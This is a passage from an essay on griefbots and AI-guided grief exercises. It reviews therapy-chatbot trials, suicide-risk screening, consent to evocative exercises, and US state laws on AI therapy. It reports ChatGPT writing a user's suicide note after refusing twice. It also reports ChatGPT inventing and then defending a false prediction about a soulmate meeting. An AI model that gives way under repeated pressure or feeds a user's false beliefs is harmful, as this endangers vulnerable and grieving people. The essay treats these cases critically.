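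Ward traces the problem to "boundary conflation". A griefbot may repeat something the person wrote, extend an opinion they held or invent an event, all in the same familiar voice. Ward compares this to a biography of an author the reader knows well, with made-up passages inserted but not marked. The parts the reader recognises make the made-up ones more believable. Wanting only closeness, and no information, doesn't protect the user, because anyone who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought.

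An experiment unrelated to grief shows that chatbots can alter memory. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a crime and then questioned them about it, including five misleading questions. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a survey. The chatbot misled them in 36.4% of their responses. A week later, the chatbot group had as many false memories as before and was still more confident in them than the control group.

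Those questions were deliberately misleading, and the participants were recalling a stranger's crime rather than their own childhood. People may be harder to mislead about a grandmother they knew for twenty years. But they may also want to believe a tender story about her, and may hear many such stories over months. Li and Lan did not test anyone's memory before and after use, so nobody knows how common lasting memory distortion is.

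Ward thinks the risk depends on design. A griefbot could, for instance, mark which statements come from the dead person's writing and which are guesses. That would probably help a user who wanted to check, but Manning and colleagues' participants paid little attention to how their griefbots were framed.

### Griefbots as part of therapy

Hatherley and colleagues argue that griefbots could have a place in grief therapy if a mental health professional recommends or oversees their use with a therapeutic aim. In their example, a therapist suggests that Eric, whose mother has died of cancer, create a simulation of her and talk to it for a week. Eric keeps a journal of how he feels during and after each conversation, and he and the therapist discuss it at the next session.

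The proposal extends graded exposure, in which a client faces something painful in increasingly difficult steps. Eric might write his mother a letter, then speak to an empty chair as if she were sitting in it, then talk to a griefbot that simulates her. A therapist could also use a griefbot early in grief and phase it out, as a gradual goodbye. Making the griefbot might itself help, much as drawing a portrait does in art therapy, because Eric has to decide how his mother spoke and which of her contradictions to keep.

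Talking to a griefbot may not be the kind of exposure that has worked in trials. In CGT and in Richard Bryant's therapy, clients face the fact that the person died. A griefbot that speaks as Eric's mother and asks about his day makes her seem present, and may let him avoid the fact that she died.

Hatherley and colleagues use fictionalism to explain how someone can talk to a griefbot without being deluded. Fictionalism is the view that people can say useful things within a fiction without believing them literally. On this view, someone who types "I miss you, Mum" is playing a kind of make-believe. In one version of the theory, the griefbot is like an improvising actor who has studied a character sketch, and the mourner is a co-author of the scene.

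Descriptive fictionalism holds that users of these programs already treat the exchange as make-believe, while prescriptive fictionalism holds that they should, whether or not it comes naturally. Joshua Barbeau, who made a chatbot of his dead fiancée, Jessica, fits the descriptive claim fairly well. He said he knew intellectually that it wasn't her, "but your emotions are not an intellectual thing." Rebecca Nolan fits it less well. She was building a simulation of her father when she learned that her mother was dying, and part of her hoped that if it worked she wouldn't have to lose her mother too. A therapist can notice when a client like Nolan is starting to treat the simulation as real.

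Hatherley and colleagues then answer five objections.

| Objection | Their reply |
| --- | --- |
| Griefbots interfere with healthy grieving | People accept antidepressants in grief, so what matters is whether a treatment works, not whether it is natural |
| They deceive patients | Most users know it is make-believe, the exercise has to feel real to work, and therapists can screen out people at risk |
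| They are addictive, and companies profit from that | The same is true of some medicines, which regulation keeps usable |
| They wrong the dead, who may not have consented or may be misrepresented | Actors take liberties with real people too, and the setting is private and supervised |
| A therapist using a deepfake of the dead person could do the same with more control | The patient helps to make a griefbot, and it draws on the dead person's own writing |

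The last two replies are in tension, because accuracy hardly matters in the reply to the objection that a griefbot misrepresents the dead, but counts as an advantage in the comparison with deepfakes.

### The same replies without a therapist

Hatherley and colleagues do not extend their argument to people who use griefbots on their own, and they consider current griefbots unready even for clinics. But most of the people in the 2026 studies used a general assistant with no therapist involved, which raises the question of how much of each reply still applies to them.

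The comparison with antidepressants is logically valid. If griefbots help people who use them alone, it doesn't matter that this is an unnatural way to grieve. But antidepressants were tested in trials before doctors prescribed them, and a doctor can stop a drug that isn't working. Someone using a griefbot to avoid accepting a death may feel better every evening and have no reason to stop.

On deception, the 2026 studies support Hatherley and colleagues' view that most users understand what they are talking to. But that understanding protects people less than Hatherley and colleagues imply in their reply. Angel knew she was talking to a program and was still badly hurt. The woman with the scarf knew it too, and still couldn't tell whether a memory was hers. The reply also relies on screening, but without a therapist, nobody checks for delusions, severe trauma or a religious objection before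 the program starts speaking as the dead person.

The reply on addiction is weakened most when the simulation runs on a general assistant, which has no prescribed dose. Medicines that can cause dependence come with a prescription, a dose and a regulator. Even those safeguards can fail, as they did in the opioid epidemic, the subject of the article that Hatherley and colleagues cite on drug companies' incentives. In another version of Eric's story, he makes the simulation himself, spends several hours a day with it, and needs a therapist to help him give it up. Hatherley and colleagues concede that regulating covert services as medical devices would be difficult, since most people use them for other things.

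The comparison of a griefbot to an actor holds about as well at home as in a clinic, at least while the mourner remembers that it is a performance. Privacy differs, however, because what a mourner tells a griefbot in a clinic might count as medical data, but ordinarily would not if typed into a consumer app.

The deepfake comparison matters less at home because there is no therapist to play the dead person. It does show that a lone user gives up having someone who chooses the dead person's words and can take them back. A role-play based on a short description also has none of the dead person's own writing to draw on, so half of the reply no longer applies.

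Even Eric's supervised week doesn't solve all of these problems, because he talks to the griefbot at home. If it told him that his mother was in hell, his therapist might not find out until the next session. Using it only during sessions would be safer, at least at first.

### No evidence yet on grief itself

Hatherley and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there was not enough evidence to tell whether griefbots help bereaved patients, harm them or make no difference. They cited no controlled trial of griefbots' effect on grief, and neither of the 2026 user studies provides the missing evidence. Manning and colleagues compared two styles of griefbot but did not aim to measure grief, and Li and Lan had no comparison group.

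A useful trial would give two groups the same grief therapy and empty-chair sessions. In one group, clients would answer for the dead person themselves. In the other, a griefbot would answer, with a therapist reading each reply first. Researchers would need to measure grief, dependence, and what participants remember about the dead person, because a griefbot could relieve someone's grief while changing their memories.

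## What an AI assistant can do at each step of such an exercise

An AI assistant can also guide an imagined conversation without playing the dead person. It would give the instructions, as a therapist would, and the mourner would supply both voices. A therapist assesses the mourner, explains the exercise, gets consent, stirs up the feeling, watches for distress, slows down when necessary, closes the exercise and follows up. A language model can write suitable words for all of these steps. It has more trouble detecting how those words affect the mourner, and it can usually do very little once the mourner stops replying.

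### Trials of therapy chatbots

No trial appears to have tested a chatbot that leads bereaved people through an empty-chair dialogue or a retelling of the death. The closest evidence comes from chatbots built to treat depression and anxiety. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot, Therabot, that writes its own replies. The researchers assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot in all three groups. People used it for about six hours on average and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

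Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot's depressed users. Because the trial compared Therabot only with a waiting list, it can't show whether Therabot works better than six hours of friendly attention.

The trial also had safeguards that a general assistant lacks. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, and that clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies. Staff still had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. That is about one safety intervention for every seven of the 106 people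 assigned to Therabot, even after screening. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a report on a later pilot, says the Therabot trial noted no adverse events, which is hard to reconcile with the 28 interventions.

The Dartmouth team built Therabot on Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A current model would probably need fewer corrections, but it would be less likely to reduce the number of safety concerns, because the 15 recorded came mostly from what users were going through.

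Other trials also exclude the people at highest risk. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a study of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness to students, excluded anyone who reported any suicidal thoughts on a screening questionnaire. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot with 299 users, excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe alcohol or drug problems, or active suicidal thoughts. It also left out anyone who completed no follow-up questionnaire, so the results could miss people who quit because the chatbot upset them.

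Results since Therabot have been mixed. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* reports a randomised trial in which young adults used an AI agent, attended group therapy or waited. Among AI users whose depression was in the clinical range at the start, 46.5% were below the cutoff afterwards, compared with 26.4% in group therapy. Neither treatment had a significant effect on post-traumatic stress, which is the problem closest to what retelling the death is meant to treat. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a British trial of the chatbot Wysa, in which depression changed by almost the same amount with Wysa (2.62 points) as without it (2.59). Only 76 patients took part, and the researchers lost touch with 30 of them.

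These trials are fair evidence that conversation with a chatbot can relieve depression and anxiety in people who are not at acute risk, but weak evidence about what happens when a general assistant starts an evocative exercise with an unscreened user.

### What people tell a chatbot

An assessment depends on what the person is willing to disclose, and people may disclose more to an assistant than to a therapist. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions about using chatbots for emotional support. People valued a listener who is always available, doesn't know who they are, doesn't judge them and can't feel burdened. Therabot's users wrote more at difficult times such as the middle of the night. The user who never apologised to their father wrote at one in the morning, when a friend would be asleep and a grief clinic closed.

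A mourner may tell an assistant something they have told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. She had a therapist, close friends and parents who were looking after her, but none of them knew she was suicidal. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and had told it about her suicidal thoughts.

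ChatGPT praised Rottenberg's courage, advised her to see a professional and gave her a crisis line number. It did not carry out a risk assessment. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, said that ChatGPT responded to what Rottenberg asked for rather than to her state of mind. Whiteside would have asked when the thoughts had come that day and what had happened just before, and explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist.

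Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that her daughter would have confided in other people without the chatbot. She may be right, but nobody can know, and many suicidal people told no one before chatbots existed. Rottenberg's case does show that a person may tell an assistant the most important fact in an assessment without telling their therapist. An assistant that then goes on to the next exercise wastes the advantage of having been told.

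### Finding out what the user has not said

Models have improved a great deal since Rottenberg's conversations. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models in simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. Another model simulated 200 people, most of whom were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drugs and alcohol. Some were also grieving. The simulated people often revealed the danger only gradually.

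The average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100. Scores for exploring the risk, which means asking how immediate the danger is, what is making it worse and what is protecting the person, were lower and much more varied. They averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Weaker models could therefore give warm and sensible responses without asking these important questions. Instructing a model to behave like a therapist or giving it more time to reason made almost no difference on average.

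K-Bench used simulated people, who do not get bored, lie out of shame or close the app as real users might. A language model also did the scoring, although it agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the items both had rated. The clinicians gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk only about two thirds of the time, so when an assistant misjudges it, some professionals might have made the same mistake.

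Models also seem to have a good idea of when grief needs treatment. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for advice about 19 cases, including a person whose spouse had died three weeks earlier. They wrote each case as a clinician, a relative and the person concerned might describe it. For the bereaved person, 6% of replies recommended complicated grief therapy when the question was open, and about half did when the question was whether any therapy would help. But 211 of the 246 replies that mentioned this therapy said it was not needed yet or would be needed only if the grief persisted, which is close to what Shear tells therapists.

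Unlike the models tested by Flathers and colleagues, the assistant in the opening case has not been told the date of the death. Before suggesting any exercise, it would have to ask when and how the father died, whether the user is alone and safe, and whether they have had thoughts of ending their life. A therapist might spread those questions over an hour. In a chat at one in the morning, answering them can feel like filling in a form, so an assistant does better to ask one at a time and respond to each answer.

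### A check for suicidal thoughts among 1,000 bereaved users

Such a check could miss some people who have suicidal thoughts. Suppose that 1,000 bereaved adults write to an assistant and that 98 of them have prolonged grief disorder (PGD), based on the pooled estimate of 9.8% for non-violent deaths. About 30% of participants in the 2016 trial of complicated grief treatment had suicidal thoughts at the start. If the same is true of these 98 people, about 29 of them have suicidal thoughts. A check that detects 90% of people with suicidal thoughts would find 26 of them and miss 3.

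If none of the other 971 people has suicidal thoughts and the check wrongly flags 10% of them, it produces 97 false alarms, almost four for every person it correctly finds. A more precise check would produce far fewer. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An automated judge flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, a false alarm rate of about 0.8%. At that rate, the check would produce about 8 false alarms among the 971 people.

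Some people without PGD also have suicidal thoughts. *Suicidality in Patients With Complicated Grief* (2006) cites a study of bereaved elderly spouses in which 57% of those with complicated grief and 24% of those without it had suicidal thoughts. If 24% of the 902 users without PGD have such thoughts, that adds 216 people.

| Who has suicidal thoughts | Total | Found | Missed | False alarms if the check wrongly flags 10% | False alarms if it wrongly flags 0.8% |
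| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% of people with PGD and nobody else | 29 | 26 | 3 | 97 | 8 |
| 30% of people with PGD and 24% of the rest | 246 | 221 | 25 | 75 | 6 |

The 24% figure may be too high for bereaved people of all ages, and the 9.8% figure is probably too high for PGD. Even so, an assistant that asked about suicide only when a user seemed to have PGD could miss most of the people it needed to find.

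Detecting 90% is also optimistic, because it assumes that people answer honestly. If half of the 29 people with PGD and suicidal thoughts deny having them, the check would find 13 and miss 16. The result for Ash is also inconclusive. It rests on only six cases, so the true detection rate could be as low as 54%, and the clinicians could count only people who had put something in writing. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

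OpenAI's own figures suggest that people rarely put suicidal thoughts in writing. The company estimates, according to NPR, that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is only one or two in every 1,000, though it would be 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. The rate is probably higher among bereaved users. Planning is also rarer than passing thoughts of suicide, so the gap between 0.15% and 24% is not entirely because people keep such thoughts to themselves.

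Some people write about self-harm or suicide in ways that software doesn't recognise. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how strong the urge was. Ash's separate safety classifier did not react when the user wrote only in code. A grieving person who writes "I just want to be with him" may be expressing ordinary longing or a plan to die. An assistant can ask which one the user means, which is usually better than guessing.

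How much harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that nobody needed a call. Finding 26 people is worth 97 false alarms if the only consequence is a gentle question, but if each false alarm ends the conversation with a crisis number, some mourners will learn not to mention how much they miss the person who died.

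### Explanation and consent

An assistant is well suited to explaining an exercise. It can describe an empty-chair dialogue in plain words, say why some therapists use it and what tends to be hard about it, and answer the same question repeatedly and patiently. The models in K-Bench scored consistently well on psychological knowledge. The user can also return to the written explanation later, which is harder with one spoken in a clinic.

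Consent is more difficult. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* lists, among the risks of therapy chatbots, that users may credit them with clinical authority. A user who believes the assistant has worked out what they need may type "ok" to an exercise they would rather avoid. A therapist in the room could see reluctance on the user's face, but the assistant has only the typed "ok", which an eager user might also send.

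The assistant can make it easier for the user to say no by offering an alternative in the same message, such as continuing to talk. It can also say that it isn't a therapist. Many of the chatbots that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed gave users a similar explanation at the start. One research team held a 30-minute video call with each participant to explain what its chatbot could and couldn't do.

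### Four replies to the same message

The assistant could answer the opening message about the apology at any of the four levels of intensity.

| Level | A possible reply | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Talking about him | "I'm so sorry. What happened between the two of you?" | The assistant follows up with "I'm sure he knew", and the user gives up trying to explain why he didn't |
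| 2. Writing an unsent letter | "Some people write down what they wish they'd said. Would you like to try that, or would you rather just talk?" | The assistant offers to draft the letter, and the apology is no longer the user's own |
| 3. Speaking to him | "If you want to, imagine him across the table. What would you tell him?" | The user pictures him in the hospital bed where he died |
| 4. Hearing his answer | "Now sit where he was sitting. What does he say back?" | The father refuses the apology, and the user closes the app |

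The mistake at the first level is easy to miss because the reply sounds kind. The assistant knows nothing about the father, so "I'm sure he knew" is a guess presented as comfort. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out that emotional support from language models can be risky even when the exchange seems ordinary and helpful.

At the second level, an assistant can ask what the mourner would put in the letter's opening line and leave the rest to them. The assistant could write a graceful apology in seconds, but if a letter helps, it is because the mourner has to find the words.

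The third and fourth levels don't work well in a text chat. A user whose eyes are closed can't read the next instruction, and opening them to type interrupts the imagined scene. Typing may make the exercise milder because it is more like writing a letter, but the assistant then receives only what the user chooses to write down. With a voice assistant, the user can keep their eyes closed, but the assistant may mistake a pause for the end of the user's turn and start speaking while they are gathering the courage to continue.

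An assistant can ask Neimeyer's questions about clothes and posture one at a time, which would be a gentler start than telling the user that the father is in the room and listening.

Olisaeloka and colleagues describe ExpandXR, the therapy chatbot closest to this kind of work. AI characters appear in augmented reality while a patient practises facing something difficult. Its developers worked with military veterans and clinicians. A therapist watches throughout and can make the scene easier or end it.

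*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that distress fell and stayed lower after one session with a chatbot that helps people reconsider their beliefs about a breakup, which suggests that a single AI exercise can help with a loss. But reconsidering a belief is closer to talking about the father than to hearing him reply, and a former partner, unlike the father, is still alive.

### When the user goes silent

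Suppose the user accepts the fourth-level invitation, writes "He says it's too late", and then sends nothing. They may be crying, asleep, feeling much better, or in danger, and the assistant can't tell which. A therapist in the same room would see what was happening, and one on a video call would see most of it.

A text assistant normally produces a reply only when a message arrives, so it can't ask whether the user is all right during the silence. If the user comes back forty minutes later and writes "sorry", the assistant may have no record of the gap unless the app attaches the time to each message.

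A voice assistant could in principle detect sobbing, slurred speech or a long silence, and respond aloud. If the software converts speech to text before the model receives it, most of the crying is lost. Even a system that processes sound directly can't detect that someone has put their head in their hands.

An assistant can ask by text for distress ratings from 0 to 100, which would fill part of this gap. A rise from 40 to 95 would be informative regardless of how the user's messages read. But the method fails when users stop answering, and those users may be in the most trouble.

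### Slowing down

When a user's words do show distress, models respond to it, though not always by slowing down. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) analysed 3,170 replies in simulated conversations. As a user's estimated distress rose, the model explained and taught less, reassured more, and referred people elsewhere more often (by 8.7 percentage points). It gave about as much advice as before, and over half of all its replies contained advice.

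When a therapist sees a client's distress rising beyond what the client can manage, more warmth is welcome, but the therapist also changes the task. They might move from the father's answer back to the letter, or from the letter to the room the client is sitting in. An assistant can write "Let's leave that there for now. What can you see around you?" as well as anyone, but nobody seems to have tested whether assistants do so at the right moment in a grief exercise.

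Developers can also build caution into the software. One team programmed its chatbot to bypass ChatGPT whenever self-harm came up and give fixed replies with crisis line details. This makes the response predictable, but it can feel abrupt to someone halfway through a conversation with their father. The review by Olisaeloka and colleagues found the most visible failures in chatbots that relied mainly on written instructions to the model. HopeBot, for instance, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance, though it ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

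It is harder for an AI assistant to keep to a limit in a long conversation. ChatGPT refused the first two times Sophie Rottenberg asked it to write her suicide note. The third time, it wrote the note she left for her parents. Her mother, Reiley, said the note didn't sound like Sophie.

*ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes the two months that Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter with no thoughts of suicide, spent in "an AI rabbit hole". ChatGPT told Small that she would meet her soulmate by a bench on the Californian coast just before sunset on 27 April. According to transcripts that she shared with NPR, she went to look at the place beforehand and found no bench. That should have ended the story, but ChatGPT told her that it had the location slightly wrong and sent her to a beach a mile away.

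A mourner who spends weeks on an imagined conversation could get similar treatment. If they decide that the father's reply was a real message, a model that goes along with each new step may strengthen the belief. Both of these conversations took place in or before 2025, and newer models may be better at maintaining a position. K-Bench can't show whether they do so over weeks, because each of its conversations ended after 20 turns, some before the model had reached a safety plan.

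### Closing the exercise and following up

An assistant can end an exercise much as a therapist would. It can invite the user to put the scene aside until tomorrow, ask for a final distress rating and help them choose something pleasant to do, though there are fewer options in the middle of the night. ArtTheraCat, an art therapy chatbot in the review, let users stop at any point and then gave them a supportive message and a summary of the session.

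An assistant can give a closing message only if the user says they are stopping. Someone who shuts the laptop after "He says it's too late" doesn't get one. The assistant could partly avoid this by agreeing with the user before the exercise on how it will end, including what the user will do if they feel worse and whom they could call. This adds a few lines of explanation, but the user then has the plan even if they leave halfway.

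A general assistant differs most from a clinician at the follow-up step, because a clinician can phone the next day. Vowels and colleagues note that general-purpose chatbots usually can't verify who or where a user is, contact a suitable service or confirm that the person got help. An assistant with memory could ask about the father, but only if the user wrote again, perhaps for help with a spreadsheet. Some users would find the question thoughtful and others intrusive.

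Software can be designed to send the first message. *Family Bereavement Support Interventions in Specialist Adult Palliative Care* describes Grief Coach, a programme that texts bereaved people. Subscribers liked it, and those who had used it for six months or more found it somewhat more helpful than newer subscribers did, perhaps partly because people who found it useless had left.

An assistant could also involve someone who knows the user. In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional Trusted Contact feature to ChatGPT. The user names a person who agrees to the role. If ChatGPT detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify this person, and a small trained team reviews the situation. If the team sees a serious concern, the contact receives a short message without details of the chat. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that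 the feature was a small step in the right direction and that a user could get around it by opening another account.

The feature reacts to signs of suicide or self-harm, so it would probably do nothing for a user who has heard their father refuse the apology and lies awake until morning but has written nothing about suicide.

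## Should an assistant start such an exercise unasked?

People normally consent to an exercise before it starts, but an evocative instruction can start one as soon as it is read. By the time the user in the opening case has read "Close your eyes and picture him in the room with you," they may already be picturing their father. If they refuse then, they can only stop an exercise that has already begun.

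A user can read most suggestions from an assistant, such as "You could call your sister," and decide not to follow them. But reading an instruction to picture their dead father brings him to mind before they can decline. If they stop then, the exercise ends while the distress is fresh, which is one of the reasons researchers give for the poor results of debriefing.

An ordinary question such as "What was he like?" may bring a user's dead father to mind as vividly as the exercise does, and few people would say that an assistant needs permission to ask it. The difference is one of degree, but it matters. The question lets the user choose what to talk about, such as the father's job or his sense of humor, whereas the exercise tells them to imagine him in the room, listening, and then tells them what to do next. People who mention a death also expect questions about it, but few would expect to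 be told to speak to the dead.

A few words can turn a question into an exercise. If an assistant asks a grieving user "What would you have wanted to tell your father?", the user is still talking to the assistant about him. "Tell him now" would have the user speak to the father directly. An assistant could reasonably ask the first without permission. If the user answers "Dad, I'm sorry", they have started speaking to him unprompted. The assistant needn't correct them or reply as the father. It can ask what it was like to write that and whether they want to go on.

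### An offer that is easy to refuse

An assistant can suggest the exercise without starting it. It might write, "Some therapists use an exercise where you speak to the person who died as if they were sitting opposite you. It can hurt. I'm not a therapist, and I can't see how you're doing. We can also just keep talking. Would you like to try it, or not tonight?"

In this offer, the assistant names the exercise, warns that it may hurt, and presents "not tonight" as an ordinary answer. It says "the person who died" because a vivid description of the father in his chair could start the exercise by itself. Even this plain wording puts the idea in the user's mind, so making an offer reduces the consent problem but doesn't remove it.

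The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* contains a useful definition of consent, although the definition applies only when therapists use AI on recorded or transcribed sessions. Consent must be informed, specific, freely given and revocable, and accepting general terms of use does not count. By that standard, a user who clicked "I agree" when they installed an app has not consented to an exercise in which they speak to their dead father. The user can only partly withdraw from such an exercise, because they can stop at any moment but can't forget a refusal they have just imagined.

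Asking first may also make the exercise safer, but only if people can tell whether it will suit them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an imagined conversation would help 150 of 1,000 bereaved users, hurt 30 and make no difference to the rest.

| What happens | Helped | Hurt | Helped for each person hurt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant starts the exercise with everyone | 150 | 30 | 5 |
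| It offers, and half of each group accepts | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| It offers, and half of those it would help accept, but only a fifth of those it would hurt | 75 | 6 | 12.5 |
| It offers, and a fifth of those it would help accept, but half of those it would hurt | 30 | 15 | 2 |

The last row could occur if avoidance leads the people who would benefit most to refuse most often. Nobody seems to have measured which row is closest to the truth. In all three rows with an offer, fewer people are hurt than if the assistant starts unasked, but fewer are helped too, so the safety argument for consent is weaker than it first appears. The moral argument doesn't depend on these numbers, because people have a claim to decide whether to face something painful, even if they would decide badly.

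### Refusing to guide the exercise at all

Campaigners for bans on AI therapy come closest to holding that an assistant should never guide such exercises. In a press release from California Senator Steve Padilla's office, Joy Alafia, who heads the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, objected to clients trusting "a technology which can fail to recognize emotional cues", though Alafia accepts that AI can complement clinicians. Padilla, who sponsored California's bill on the subject, said in another release that AI can be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself". Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* quotes the state's regulator, Mario Treto, saying that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals". All three were talking about therapy in general and did not mention grief exercises.

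Their reasoning does apply to the empty chair. An assistant can't tell whether a silent user is relieved or in danger, and the good results of supportive care suggest that many people can improve without the exercise. A flat rule is also harder for a persistent user to get around, because it has no exceptions to argue about. ChatGPT twice refused to write Sophie Rottenberg's suicide note and then wrote it.

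A user who is refused can still do the exercise by following a one-page handout with no questions about suicide, or by telling another chatbot to play the father. Huang and colleagues found that people already use language models to rehearse difficult conversations. A strict ban would let an assistant help someone practise an apology to a living brother but not to a dead father. That may be the right place to draw the line, but it would be hard to explain to the user.

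### Guiding it only when the user asks

Under a more permissive rule, the assistant would guide the exercise for a user who asked but never bring it up. Someone who asks for an empty-chair dialogue has probably heard of it and had time to think about it. The rule also stops a company from using emotional exercises to keep people chatting, since the assistant can't propose one. People who seek grief help on their own have also tended to benefit more from it, although that may be because they were more distressed.

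The main fault of waiting for users to ask is that they can't ask for an exercise they have never heard of. A user who has been in therapy may know the phrase "empty chair", but someone who has never met a therapist might need the exercise just as much and know only that something is unfinished.

Requests are often vague. A grieving user who says "I wish I could tell him" may only be expressing a wish. If the user asks "Is there anything people do about this?", an assistant that described writing an unsent letter or speaking to an empty chair would be answering the question. Much of the disagreement over whether an assistant should wait for a request or offer an exercise disappears if a general request for help counts as a reason to describe the options.

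### Offering it and waiting

Offering the exercise first tells the user that it exists and lets them decide whether to begin. The offer takes one message, and if the user says no, the conversation can go on as before.

An offer may also imply that the user's grief needs treatment, which most grief doesn't. A user who wanted company could take it as a sign that they are grieving badly. An assistant that offers the exercise in its first reply has hardly heard the story, so it would do better to listen first and make the offer only if the user wants help with something left unsaid. If the user ignores the offer, repeating it would start to feel like pressure.

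### Keeping it inside a tested and supervised product

Hatherley and colleagues, who defend griefbots only as part of therapy, discuss the bioethicist Craig Klugman's suggestion that griefbots might need US Food and Drug Administration approval and a prescription. The suggestion leaves open whether every griefbot would need a prescription or only those that people use as treatment.

An assistant could come closest to starting an evocative exercise responsibly in a supervised product, which would largely solve the consent problem. Someone who joins a grief programme after having its exercises explained has agreed to them in outline, so the software could introduce the next one without being asked. A clinician would also have assessed the person and could phone them the next day.

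No supervised product appears to have been tested in a trial for grief, and most bereaved people who write to an assistant use a general one. Telling them to wait for a supervised version is reasonable for the hardest exercises, but it seems excessive for an unsent letter, since people wrote to the dead long before therapists suggested it.

### Starting freely

It is hard to find a published argument that an assistant should begin these exercises unasked, though some of the premises for one have defenders. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state's law could prematurely deny residents "a new form of safe and effective treatment". Hatherley and colleagues call it infantilising to treat bereaved people as too vulnerable to distinguish fiction from reality. Both arguments are about access, and a person can accept them and still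 want the assistant to ask first.

One could argue that an assistant should start unasked because therapy is scarce and expensive, and at one in the morning there may be nobody else to turn to. Avoidance keeps some people's grief going, and a person who avoids a memory is likely to turn down an offer to face it. Friends ask "What would you tell him if he were here?" without asking permission first, and on this view an assistant that asks permission for everything would be a worse companion than an ordinary friend.

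The scarcity of grief treatment is a good reason to offer the exercise, but not to start it unasked, since an offer takes the user only a few seconds to read. Avoidance is a stronger reason, because people who avoid their grief would decline an offer. But the patients who benefited from facing a death in Richard Bryant's trial had agreed to it, had a therapist with them and did it repeatedly. Surprising an avoidant person with the exercise once could strengthen the avoidance if they escape by closing the app.

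The comparison with friends is partly right, because an assistant should be free to ask the kinds of question a considerate friend would. But friends usually know how the death happened, can see when they have gone too far, and can come round the next morning. They also rarely lead an exercise in which the other person has to speak to the dead.

An assistant that misjudges the moment can also upset far more people than a friend who does, because it applies much the same habit to everyone who mentions a death. If a million users mention one, a mistake that affects one in a thousand of them would affect a thousand people.

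### State bans on AI therapy

US states have written most of the rules aimed specifically at AI therapy. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that five states passed restrictions in 2026, after Illinois and Nevada in 2025. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists the five as Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

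Other counts differ because people disagree about what to include. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app company, lists six states, including Utah, which permits these chatbots, but not Colorado or Maine. Tennessee's law, as Moen describes it, only stops companies from advertising or presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, so calling it a "ban on AI therapy" overstates what it does.

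Illinois has one of the broadest laws. Only a licensed professional may provide or offer therapy to the public, and the law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling, and public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A printed guide to the empty-chair exercise would clearly qualify as self-help, but the law doesn't specify whether a live conversation with an AI system could.

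The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from supplying an AI system that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. It also bars them from programming the system to suggest, even implicitly, that it can give such care. Fines can reach $15,000 per violation. A general assistant that knows about the empty chair technique is probably not specifically programmed for therapy, but one whose developer wrote instructions for running grief exercises would be closer to meeting that description.

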